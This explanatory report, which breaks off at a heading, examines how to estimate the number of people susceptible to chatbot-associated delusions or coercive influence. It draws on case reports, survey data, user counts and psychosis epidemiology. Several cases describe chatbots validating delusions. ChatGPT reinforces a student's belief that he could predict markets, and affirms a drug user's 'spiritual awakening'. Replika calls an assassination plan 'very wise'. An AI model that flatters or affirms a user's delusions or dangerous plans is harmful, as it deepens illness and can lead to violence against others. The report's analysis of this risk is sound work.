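# Estimating how many people are susceptible to delusion or coercive influence from chatbots

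## What is being counted

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT converse in ordinary language using large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict plausible continuations. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that talking to chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, *Characterizing the spiral*, 2026). By 2025 newspapers were reporting on users who had come to believe, after long conversations, that they had a mission to save the world, or that the chatbot was conscious and loved them. Some users had also begun to let a chatbot make their decisions. Nobody knows how many other people could be affected in these ways. Journalists found many of the early cases, and clinicians have since written up others. The available figures often measure different things.

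*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT intensely while working on his master's thesis, and gradually began discussing deeply personal matters with it, at first to get advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed a severe manic episode. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT's replies consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians, grew erratic, and voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward, where staff gave him benzodiazepines (sedatives) against his will. Doctors found no drug use and no sign of physical illness.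 His symptoms faded gradually after he was discharged, and seven months later he was well and working full time.

Munkholm and Østergaard think the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The doctors looked for the usual alternative explanations and found none, so the evidence is about as clear as a single case can provide. But some people have a first manic episode in their twenties without ever using a chatbot, and no examination can show whether this man would have had one anyway. Anyone counting cases from records has to decide whether to classify his as psychosis, mania or delusion, and whether to record that ChatGPT harmed him or only that he fell ill while using it.

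### Delusion, psychosis, mania and coercive influence

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines a *delusion* as a fixed belief that is "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The World Health Organization's classification adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. The man in the case had delusions of grandeur (belief in an exceptional power or mission) and of reference (belief that public or chance events concern oneself). Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that the definition does not cleanly separate delusions from religious experience, conspiracy theories or overvalued ideas (beliefs that dominate a person's life but are less fixed than delusions). Two careful raters can therefore disagree about the same transcript, and any count made from transcripts depends on which beliefs the raters classify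 as delusions.

*Psychosis* is a broader term than *delusion*. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) describes it as a syndrome in which a clinically significant distortion of reality appears mainly as delusions or hallucinations (perceptions with no outside stimulus). It may also include disorganised thinking. Psychiatrists use the term *delusional disorder* when a person has delusions and few other symptoms, and the reported chatbot cases mostly resemble this. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) notes that hallucinations and disorganised thinking appear far less often than delusions in the available accounts.

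*Mania* is a disturbance of mood and energy in which a person is elated or irritable for days or weeks, with racing thoughts, fast talk and little sleep. It may include delusions, as it did for the student, but many manic people have none. Chatbots may also contribute to mania in a different way than they contribute to delusions. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard proposes that a chatbot could contribute to mania by reinforcing elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, increasing hypersexuality or reducing sleep, and he doubts that reinforcing false beliefs is the main mechanism. A statistic that combines psychosis and mania, such as OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of either, therefore cannot be used to count delusions without an assumption about how many cases are of each kind.

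*Coercive influence* is a separate outcome, and harder to define. Medical ethicists use "coercion" narrowly. *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare* sets out the standard account, in which coercion requires an intended and credible threat, persuasion works through reasons that a person remains free to reject, and manipulation falls between them. Chatbots seldom threaten anyone, so the relevant sense is closer to the one in research on cults: sustained influence that replaces a person's own judgement through isolation, dependence or submission to authority. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, a survey of Italian psychologists, lists six strategies that abusive groups use: isolation, control of information, control over personal life, emotional abuse, indoctrination into an absolute belief system, and the imposition of a unique authority. In the literature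 behind that list, the strategies are intentional and their purpose is to dominate members. A chatbot user can end up isolated and obedient without anyone showing that the chatbot had such a purpose, so a usable definition has to rest on what happens to the user.

Some of the signs are visible in conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) lists several, including asking the chatbot's permission, telling it that its judgement is better than one's own, panicking when it is unavailable, and refusing every other source of support. A single remark of this kind proves little, because a user may sincerely trust a chatbot's judgement over their own about a recipe. A pattern of such remarks over time would make a case. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin et al., 2026) observes that users in some reports willingly hand over decisions and moral reasoning. It distinguishes this from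 the psychotic experience of an outside force controlling one's mind, which patients feel as an intrusion. A user can therefore come under coercive influence without having delusions, and a survey of psychotic symptoms would miss that person.

### Why many clinicians avoid "AI psychosis"

The popular name for all this is "AI psychosis". The psychiatrist James MacCabe, in a *WIRED* interview excerpted in Garson's *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, called the term a misnomer because he saw no evidence that chatbots affect any feature of psychosis other than delusions. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident who leads a study of patients' chat logs, told UCSF Magazine in *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that the name implies direct causation, "which may not be true". He compares heavy chatbot use to a patient's habit of taking many showers at the start of each manic episode, which is an early sign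 of the mania but does not cause it. Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated" to avoid implying causation, and suggest that "AI-associated delusions" describes most cases more accurately.

The most serious problem for anyone making an estimate is that the popular term "AI psychosis" can cover very different conditions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier paper by Au Yeung and another team, tested how chatbots respond to simulated delusions. It defined AI psychosis as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use. Nielsen and Osler object that a person with generalised anxiety who worries more and sleeps worse would meet this definition without having lost touch with reality. Augustin and colleagues use a much narrower category, restricting AI-associated delusions to persistent false beliefs that user and chatbot actively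 build together over sustained interaction. Anxiety disorders are common and jointly built delusions appear to be rare, so two studies of the same users could report very different figures and both be correct by their own definitions.

"AI-associated delusion" is a more useful term for estimation than the popular label. It means a delusion that begins or worsens during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. The popular label can directly distort a count, because users who fear being thought psychotic may keep quiet in a survey or a consultation. Nielsen and Osler grant, however, that a striking phrase puts pressure on companies to install safeguards, and Au Yeung and colleagues think that a recognised name could help clinicians notice a pattern they would otherwise miss.

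### Four roles a chatbot may play

The question of cause remains even when the name leaves it out. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous sort cases by the chatbot's role in a 2026 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, explained the scheme in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*.

As a catalyst, the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no previous psychotic illness. The student with the stock-market method may be an example. Torous regards this as the truest form of AI psychosis and as very hard to prove. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises hospital records in which the chatbot was a catalyst in few cases and was most commonly an amplifier.

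A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it worsens symptoms that were already there. Torous imagines a patient who manages a diagnosed illness well until a simulated romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night. The patient loses friends, and the illness returns.

A chatbot acts as a coauthor when it contributes to a developing story that moves the user towards dangerous action. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his "girlfriend", a chatbot on the companion app Replika, that he was an assassin. The chatbot replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan "very wise".

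A chatbot has the object role when a delusion is about it. For example, a person in the early stages of schizophrenia might grow suspicious and start to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous says that without the chatbot, the person would probably still develop schizophrenia, presumably with a delusion about something else.

One chatbot can play several of these roles for the same person, and a clinician who sees the patient only after the illness is established may be unable to tell which came first. The roles are still useful for counting because they differ in what would have happened without chatbots. A catalyst case would not have occurred, an amplifier case might have been milder or come later, and a case in which the chatbot was merely the object would have occurred anyway.

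### Susceptible people, affected people, attributable cases

Public debate confuses three quantities. A *susceptible person* would develop a delusion, become more deluded, or come under coercive influence, given a stated kind and amount of chatbot use. An *affected person* uses a chatbot and already has a delusion or is under coercive influence, whatever the cause. An *attributable case* is the onset or worsening of either condition that would not have happened without the chatbot.

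In an invented example, 100,000 adults who use a chatbot now and then are followed for a year. Of these, 1,000 would develop or deepen a delusion within the year if they talked to the chatbot for four hours a day over eight weeks, so they are the people susceptible at that exposure. Only 50 of them actually use it that heavily, and all 50 develop or deepen a delusion. Among the other 950, 250 do so because of illness rather than the chatbot, and they keep using it occasionally while delusional. The other 700 stay well, so 300 people are affected in total. If 20 of the 50 heavy users would have had their episode that year anyway, only 30 cases are attributable to the chatbot.

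The same group, in the same year, therefore includes 1,000 susceptible people, 300 affected people and 30 attributable cases. A newspaper that reported the 300 as victims of the chatbot would overstate its effect tenfold, and a company that cited the 30 as the number of people at risk would understate the susceptible population by a factor of more than thirty. The three counts can also change by different amounts. If heavy use spread to 500 of the 1,000 susceptible people, and the same proportion of these users would have fallen ill anyway, attributable cases would rise from 30 to 300 and affected people from 300 to 570, while the number of susceptible people would not change.

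Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news but did not see one. Nielsen and Osler reason that if chatbots could bring on psychosis in healthy people, higher rates of clinical incidents should already be apparent. The example shows why the absence of a visible wave is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. In the imagined group, the *background rate*, the rate at which the outcome would occur among the same people without chatbots, is 270 per 100,000 in the year. The 30 cases attributable to chatbots raise it by 11%. A psychiatrist with an ordinary caseload would hardly notice such a rise, though across hundreds of millions of users it would be a great many people.

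It can be nearly impossible to tell how much a chatbot contributed to a single patient's illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. By his account, ChatGPT's replies affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and played down the possibility that he was manic. He is plainly an affected person, but only a comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot could begin to show whether the conversations made his episode longer or worse than the drugs alone would have.

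### Incidence and prevalence

The two main kinds of illness rate are *incidence* and *prevalence*. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a period, and epidemiologists often express it per 100,000 person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for one year. Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. Point prevalence refers to a single moment, period prevalence to any time within a stated interval such as a week or a year, and lifetime prevalence to any time in life so far.

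When a condition is uncommon and its rate has been steady for some time, the two kinds are linked by a simple approximation:

point prevalence ≈ incidence × average duration

The proportion of people counted as having AI-associated delusions depends on the period covered, so a figure means little without it. Suppose that these delusions arise at 30 per 100,000 person-years and last two months, a sixth of a year, on average. At any moment, about 5 people in 100,000 have one. Over a year, about 35 do, including the 5 who were ill at the start and the 30 who fell ill later. Over fifty years at the same rate, with nobody falling ill twice, the figure reaches about 1,500.

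Point prevalence depends on how long cases last. The student recovered within months, and Nielsen and Osler think that many of the cases known from the press look like acute and transient psychotic disorder, which comes on quickly and clears within weeks. A survey of current symptoms will find few such people. If the same 30 new cases a year lasted ten years each, point prevalence would be 300 instead of 5. The approximation also assumes a steady state, which chatbot use has not reached. When exposure is growing quickly, long-lasting cases have not had time to accumulate, so dividing prevalence by duration underestimates incidence.

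### The basic estimate

An estimate of new cases in a period has three factors:

cases = *N* × *s* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of people with a stated exposure, such as an hour or more of personal conversation with a chatbot each day. The factor *s* is the share of those people who are susceptible at that exposure, and *p* is the probability that an exposed, susceptible person shows the outcome within the period. If "susceptible" means that the person would show the outcome in that period, *p* is 1 by definition, as it was for the 50 heavy users above. Nobody can observe such a disposition in practice, so researchers have to use a stand-in, such as a past psychotic episode or a questionnaire score, and *p* is then the probability that an exposed person with that history or score shows the outcome.

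The product includes people in the susceptible group who would have fallen ill without any chatbot. Counting only the cases attributable to chatbots means replacing *p* with *p* − *p*₀, where *p*₀ is the probability that the same people would have the outcome over the same period without chatbots. Sarma raises the possibility that chatbot use brings forward an episode that would have happened anyway. Moving an episode from next year to this year adds a case to this year's total and removes one from next year's, so even the corrected estimate depends partly on the length of the study.

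Multiplying *N* from usage statistics by *s* from a survey of the general population assumes that exposure and susceptibility are independent, and there are good reasons to think they are not. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people into intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. Loneliness and lack of sleep can also increase both susceptibility and chatbot use. Someone awake at four in the morning, for example, has time to use a chatbot and few people to talk to instead.

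Suppose that 1% of 100,000 users are susceptible and 1% use the chatbot heavily. If the two traits are independent, 1% of the 1,000 heavy users are susceptible, which is 10 people. But if one in ten susceptible people becomes a heavy user, 100 of the heavy users are susceptible, and multiplying the two percentages gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of ten. The formula therefore requires the share of susceptible people *among those with the exposure*, which no general survey provides.

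Because of the same dependence, a naive estimate can overstate the chatbot's share of the blame even while it undercounts the people affected. Some people use the chatbot heavily because an episode has already begun, like the patient in the shower. If we compare their rate of delusions with that of light users and attribute the whole difference to the chatbot, we count an early symptom as a cause.

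### Five checks on a borrowed rate

Few direct measurements exist, so most estimates rely on *borrowed rates*, which are measured in another setting, such as cult recruitment, and applied to chatbot users. A borrowed rate can substitute for one of the factors only to the extent that the two settings match in outcome, exposure, population, period and how cases are identified.

*Outcome.* The source must have counted the condition being estimated, at the same severity. A rate for "any adverse symptom" will inflate an estimate of delusions, and a rate for hospital admissions will shrink it, since many delusional people never enter a hospital. A mismatch in kind is worse than a mismatch in severity. Multiplying the rate of strong attachment to a chatbot by a small number does not give a rate of delusion, unless that number comes from a study that measured how often attachment leads to delusion.

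*Exposure.* People in the source setting must have had an exposure similar in kind and amount to that of the chatbot users whose risk is being estimated. Torous lists conditions often present when harm occurs: conversations of thousands of messages, the belief that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps the use of voice. Most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe meet none of these conditions. A rate from an intense setting therefore overstates the risk to ordinary users, and a rate averaged over ordinary users understates the risk to the heaviest users. The exposure must also have taken place. Psychiatric News summarises a study of hospital records in which researchers found 28 patients whose psychosis was linked with chatbot use. They found another 28 who had delusions about AI but no evidence of having used generative AI, so searching only by the theme of the delusion would have doubled the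 count.

A population's age, psychiatric history, country and living conditions all change its risk. A rate from psychiatric patients will be far too high for users in general, and a rate from all adults may be too low for a companion app whose users are younger and lonelier than average. Au Yeung and colleagues say that the published cases come largely from English-speaking, high-income settings, so estimates based on them could be too high or too low for the rest of the world.

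*Period.* An estimate must distinguish between weekly, yearly and lifetime figures. Confusing them can cause large errors, since the figures for the invented illness above range from 5 to 1,500 per 100,000. Adding up fifty-two weekly prevalences is also a mistake, because it counts a person who is ill for ten weeks ten times. The date of measurement matters too, because companies replace their models several times a year and a rate measured while one model was in use may not hold for its successor.

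*Ascertainment* means the way cases are found, which affects how many are missed. Au Yeung and colleagues observe that dramatic cases are the most likely to reach journalists, and that figures are lacking for the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. Press reports can show that something happens, but not how often. Clinical records miss people who never seek help and those whose doctors never ask about chatbots. Questionnaires and automated classifiers reach more people, but they miss some true cases and flag some people who are unaffected. Their *sensitivity* is the share of true cases they flag, and their *specificity* is the share of non-cases they leave unflagged. For a rare outcome, specificity matters most. If 300 of the imagined 100,000 users are affected, a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 270 true cases and 997 people who have no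 delusion, making the apparent rate more than four times the real one.

Few borrowed rates will pass all five checks, but one that fails can still be useful. If the direction of the error is known, the rate can serve as a bound. For example, a rate that is too high for the users in question but otherwise sound is an upper bound on the true rate. A rate that fails two checks in opposite directions gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. This happens when a rate comes from psychiatric patients, which makes it too high, but counts only those admitted to hospital, which makes it too low. Such a rate may still be close to the true one, but there is no way to tell from the rate alone.

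## Counting the people exposed to chatbots

Chatbot companies publish user counts that run to billions, which are a starting point for estimating *N*, the number of people exposed. But these counts include anyone who used the product in a given week or month, whether they asked for one recipe or talked to the chatbot all night.

### What the companies count

OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a DoNews brief relaying a Bloomberg report. A month earlier, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in two months. An estimate that still assumes one billion weekly users is therefore about a sixth too low, even if it has no other errors.

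User counts are harder to use when they are published without a time period, such as a week or a month. The headline of AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (31 July 2026) gave none. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (October 2026) dates the first billion weekly users to August, so the July figure may have been monthly.

Huamani (2026) reported in October that the Gemini app had reached a billion users, in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Rijo (2026) specified that these were monthly users, in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Meta says that Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, also has a billion monthly users, but The News in Data notes that Meta has not updated the total since May 2025. Both assistants come with products that people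 already had, so some of their users may have tried them once because they were there.

Other Meta figures are easy to misread. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in August. That total can include people who signed up and never came back. Meta's 3.64 billion daily users are the people who opened Facebook, Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp, whether or not they talked to a chatbot.

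Anthropic had not published a user total for its chatbot Claude by 12 October, so the available figures are outside estimates. The News in Data cites an estimate of 245 million monthly users in May from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and one of 157 million for the mobile app alone in August from its competitor Similarweb. Sensor Tower also estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May, when Google was announcing 900 million. The two companies may be measuring different things, but an estimate based on Google's figure will be more than a third higher than one based on Sensor Tower's.

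Companion services are much smaller. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, has 20 million monthly users, a figure that appears to date from 2025. The investment research firm Sacra puts Replika at about 2 million. People use these services mainly for personal conversation, so the services probably account for a larger share of the relevant exposure than of total users.

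### From accounts to people

The latest user counts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI add up to 3.2 billion, but this total counts people who use several chatbots more than once. No company can match its users against a competitor's, so the extent of the overlap is unknown. The three services together could have anywhere from about 1.2 billion users, if everyone who used Gemini or Meta AI also used ChatGPT, to 3.2 billion, if nobody used more than one. The 3.2 billion total also mixes weekly and monthly figures.

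The same problem exists within a single service, because a company can see accounts and devices but not who uses them. Someone with separate work and private accounts may be counted twice, while a couple sharing a subscription may be counted as one person. The couple's combined messages can also look like those of one heavy user. Shared accounts are the bigger problem for this estimate because it depends on identifying heavy users.

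Misreported ages distort any breakdown by age group. If a fifteen-year-old registers as nineteen, the teenager is counted as an exposed adult, and any episode they have is counted as an adult case. Sacra reports that Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from conversations and check ages by biometric scan or government ID. The ban gives minors a new reason to lie about their age, so the company's age data improves only if the checks work.

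### Why "has used a chatbot" is the wrong exposure

Most reported cases of AI-associated delusions followed long, personal and repeated conversations. Counting every user as exposed would therefore overstate exposure, just as counting everyone who has ever had a glass of wine would in a study of liver disease.

Buck and Maheux surveyed young Americans for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* and found that 88.9% had used generative AI (systems that produce text or images, including chatbots). Users scored an average of 13.9 on a questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis and non-users 13.1. That difference could easily be due to chance, so exposure alone did little to distinguish people with more symptoms from people with fewer. Differences appeared only when they asked how often people used chatbots and what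 for.

### How much people use chatbots, and for what

Tong and colleagues note that ChatGPT was receiving 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Buck and Maheux give 700 million users for the same month. If those are weekly users, each sent an average of about 26 messages a week. The conversations that Torous associates with harm run to thousands of messages, so the people who have them use chatbots far more than the average user.

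Tong and colleagues list "self-expression" among the main uses of ChatGPT, with one category for relationships and personal reflection and another for games and role-play. The number of people exposed can't be calculated from the share of messages in such a category alone. Suppose that 2% of the 18 billion weekly messages were personal. Those 360 million messages could come from 360 million people who each sent one, or from 1.8 million people who each sent 200. Topic labels can also miss relevant conversations. The student who thought he could predict the stock market had started with his thesis, and a classifier might well have labeled his later messages as finance.

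Figures for time spent are scarcer. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that its users average 80 minutes a day, which The Decoder compares with 70 minutes for Instagram and 95 for TikTok. This average is hard to interpret because it may cover only people who open the app on a given day. If it does, and a quarter of monthly users open the app each day, the average monthly user spends 20 minutes a day there. The average also doesn't show how much time the heaviest users spend. If ten people average 80 minutes, nine might spend 20 minutes each and one more than ten hours.

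*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used chatbots for their mental health. The German and British surveys sampled the general population, while the American ones sampled people who already used chatbots, so the same percentage represents a larger share of the population in Germany or Britain than in the United States.

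Diel and colleagues also collected data on patients, for whom there had been almost no data. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they questioned first-time visitors to a psychotherapy outpatient unit at a German university hospital, all with at least one diagnosed mental disorder. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, most of them rarely or weekly. Of the 217 who stated how often they had done so in the past three months, 30 did so daily, or about 4% of all the patients. Users were on average nine years younger than non-users.

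Of the 197 patients who used chatbots and answered a question about personal crises, 121 had used one during a crisis, and 82 of those had found it unhelpful. The clinic specialises in conditions such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and Diel and colleagues did not include psychosis among the diagnosis groups they analysed. Their 30% figure is useful for psychotherapy patients, but there is no good reason to apply it to people with schizophrenia.

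### Young adults at elevated risk of psychosis

The survey by Buck and Maheux comes closer to the population of interest. In July 2025 they recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept 952 after removing those who failed an attention check or skipped too many questions. Respondents completed the brief version of the Prodromal Questionnaire (PQ-B), which asks about 21 experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing each one is. Buck and Maheux classed the 267 people (28%) with a distress score of 20 or more as at elevated risk. Far fewer people will ever develop a psychotic disorder. A high score means a clinician would be more likely to find the person at risk, but it does not replace the clinician's assessment.

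Among the 846 people who had used generative AI, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, against 9.9% of the low-risk group. Buck and Maheux express such differences as odds ratios. A group's odds are the number of people who report something divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio is the elevated-risk group's odds divided by the low-risk group's. It was 2.56 for use several times a day and 2.10 for six or more conversations a day. The abstract also lists use for more than 30 minutes among the differences, but the detailed results show no clear difference in session length (odds ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 2.08).

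The elevated-risk group was also more likely to see a chatbot as something like a person in their lives:

| Respondent regards an AI system as a | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 46.9% | 33.4% | 1.76 |
| Friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |
| Romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2.62 |
| Therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Sexual partner | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.92 |

People at elevated risk were about 1.75 times as likely as others to regard a chatbot as a friend (50.6% compared with 28.9%). The odds ratio is higher, at 2.52, because odds ratios exaggerate the difference in shares when an answer is common. Anyone who uses the odds ratio as a multiplier will overestimate.

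Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements describing delusion-like experiences with AI. Agreement with each statement ranged from 13.3% to 30.7% in the elevated-risk group and from 2.8% to 14.7% in the low-risk group. The widest gap in relative terms was for "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me", which 17.0% of the elevated-risk group and 3.1% of the low-risk group endorsed. People agreed most often with a statement describing AI as an attempt by powerful people to control the world. Many people hold that as a political opinion, and more than half of those who agreed with it (89 of 163) were in the low-risk group. For the rarer items, careless or joking answers from a few per cent of respondents would be enough to produce much of the agreement in the low-risk group.

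Agreeing with a statement once on a website does not show that the belief is fixed, so these percentages are not rates of delusion. Some of the association also comes from the questions themselves, because a person who already suspects that others are manipulating them may score highly on both the PQ-B and the AI statements. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap, that Prolific users may use more online tools than other young adults, and that people may misreport their own use.

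The survey was also cross-sectional (it measured everything at one time), so it cannot show whether heavy chatbot use came before or after the symptoms. Buck and Maheux found that PQ-B scores correlated most strongly with using AI for emotional support (0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and only weakly with using it to automate tasks (0.15). People in distress turning to chatbots for comfort would explain this pattern at least as well as chatbots causing the distress.

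Whatever the cause, the association means that multiplying the overall shares of vulnerable people and heavy users underestimates how many people are both. In the survey, 28.5% of AI users were at elevated risk, and 113 AI users used chatbots several times a day. If risk and frequency of use were independent, about 32 of those 113 would be at elevated risk, but the actual number was 53. Multiplying the shares would therefore miss two fifths of this group, even with the survey's crude measures of vulnerability and exposure.

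### Narrowing a billion users

The shares reported by Buck and Maheux can illustrate how much depends on the definition of exposure. Applied to a round billion users, they give the following numbers:

| Cut-off | Share of AI users in the survey | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Regards an AI system as a companion | 37.2% | 372 million |
| Regards an AI system as a therapist | 29.0% | 290 million |
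| Uses chatbots several times a day | 13.4% | 134 million |
| Typical session longer than 30 minutes | 11.2% | 112 million |
| Regards an AI system as a romantic partner | 3.8% | 38 million |

None of these rows describes conversations that are both long and personal. One way to approximate them is to count respondents who have sessions of more than 30 minutes and also see the chatbot as a therapist. The published tables do not show how many respondents met both conditions. If the two are independent, 3.3% did, or 33 million people per billion. The number could range from zero, if nobody with long sessions sees the chatbot as a therapist, to 112 million, if everyone with long sessions does. Also requiring use several times a day lowers the estimate to about 4 million if all three conditions are independent, but the upper limit is still 112 million. The true overlap is probably larger than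 independence implies, because people who confide in a chatbot have more reason to talk for longer and to come back.

These shares are a poor match for OpenAI's count of a billion users. Young Americans on a research website probably use chatbots more intensively than the average user worldwide, which makes the shares too high. But the survey's percentages include people who have used AI only once, while OpenAI counts people who used ChatGPT in a given week, which makes the shares too low. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the results can't serve as upper or lower bounds.

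The greatest danger is combining a rate measured at one cut-off with a count taken at another. Suppose a study found one new AI-associated delusion a year for every 1,000 people who have long sessions and regard the chatbot as a therapist. Applying that rate to 33 million such people gives 33,000 cases a year. Applying it to everyone who regards a chatbot as a therapist gives 290,000, and applying it to all billion users gives a million.

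## What psychosis epidemiology can supply

Epidemiologists have long counted how many people develop psychosis, and these rates are better measured than most others an estimate could use. Nearly all of them predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they show roughly how much psychosis to expect among chatbot users if chatbots had no effect. Using them to count susceptible people is much harder to justify.

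### New and lifetime cases of psychotic disorder

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, reviewed 177 publications on first episodes in adults, mostly aged 18 to 64. Their pooled rate for all psychotic disorders was 26.6 per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). The rate covers schizophrenia and related disorders, as well as mania and depression with psychotic symptoms. It excludes psychosis due to drugs or physical illness, so the man who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine would probably not count.

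Estimates vary more between studies than the narrow confidence interval suggests. Local estimates ran from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in the United States. Some of the variation is real, since men, young people and ethnic minorities have higher rates, but some comes from how researchers find cases. A first-contact study counts people when they first come to a service, while a population register covers a whole health system. For schizophrenia, first-contact studies gave a pooled rate of 13.1 and registers gave 32.8.

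Incidence also varies greatly with age. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, by Jongsma and colleagues, covers 2,774 people identified with a first episode of psychosis in England, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Brazil between 2010 and 2015. The rate of first episodes was 44.2 per 100,000 person-years at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64.

The most thorough survey of lifetime prevalence is *Lifetime prevalence of psychotic and bipolar I disorders in a general population* (Perälä et al., 2007). It screened a nationally representative sample of 8,028 people in Finland aged 30 or over, using interviews, medical examinations and national registers, then re-interviewed those who screened positive. It found that 3.06% had had a psychotic disorder at some time, or 3.48% after adding register diagnoses for people who had not taken part. Lifetime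 prevalence was 0.87% for schizophrenia and 0.42% for substance-induced psychosis. It was only 0.18% for delusional disorder, which most of the reported chatbot cases resemble.

At the pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year, someone who lived from 18 to 64 would have about a 1.25% chance of a first episode in those years. The Finnish figure is about 2.4%, even without psychoses due to drugs or medical conditions. Finland had the highest rate of non-affective psychosis (psychosis without a dominant disturbance of mood) in the review, which may explain part of the gap. The rest may be people who never reached the services where first-contact studies look for cases. A background rate of 27 per 100,000 a year is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

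Mania needs a separate calculation. Perälä and colleagues put the lifetime prevalence of bipolar I disorder, the form with full manic episodes, at 0.24%. *Comorbid Schizophrenia and Psychotic Symptoms in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that 53% of people with bipolar disorder have psychosis at some point in their lives. These figures suggest that about 0.13% of people have had bipolar I disorder with psychosis. For new cases of psychotic bipolar disorder, Jongsma and colleagues give rates of 3.6 per 100,000 person-years in first-contact studies and 15.1 in registers. None of these incidence rates include manic episodes without psychosis, so a statistic that combines psychosis and mania, such as OpenAI's weekly figure, needs to be compared with a background rate higher than 27 per 100,000.

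### Psychotic experiences

Many people who have never had a psychotic disorder have heard a voice that nobody else could, or felt sure that strangers were plotting against them. Researchers call these *psychotic experiences*. McGrath, Saha and colleagues (2015), in *Psychotic Experiences in the General Population*, analysed household interviews with 31,261 adults in 18 countries. They did not count experiences that occurred only during sleep or under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They also excluded people who reported a diagnosis of psychosis or mania, or who had taken antipsychotics for the experiences.

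Of the remaining respondents, 5.8% had ever had a psychotic experience, and 2.0% had had one in the past year. Hallucinations were more common than delusional experiences (5.2% against 1.3%). Nearly two thirds of those affected had had between one and five episodes in their lives. The 1.3% is more relevant to chatbot users, because the reported cases involve delusions far more often than hallucinations. But the interviewers asked only about plots, hidden messages, mind control, and thoughts being put into or taken out of one's head, so the survey could have missed the beliefs in the best-known chatbot cases, such as having a mission to save the world or being loved by a machine.

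In *An updated and conservative systematic review and meta-analysis of epidemiological evidence*, Linscott and van Os (2012) combined results from 61 cohorts and found a somewhat higher prevalence of psychotic experiences, 7.2%. The median annual incidence was 2.5%, more than ninety times the pooled incidence of psychotic disorder. The experiences went away in about 80% of the people who had them, and 7.4% later developed a psychotic disorder.

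### The clinical high-risk state

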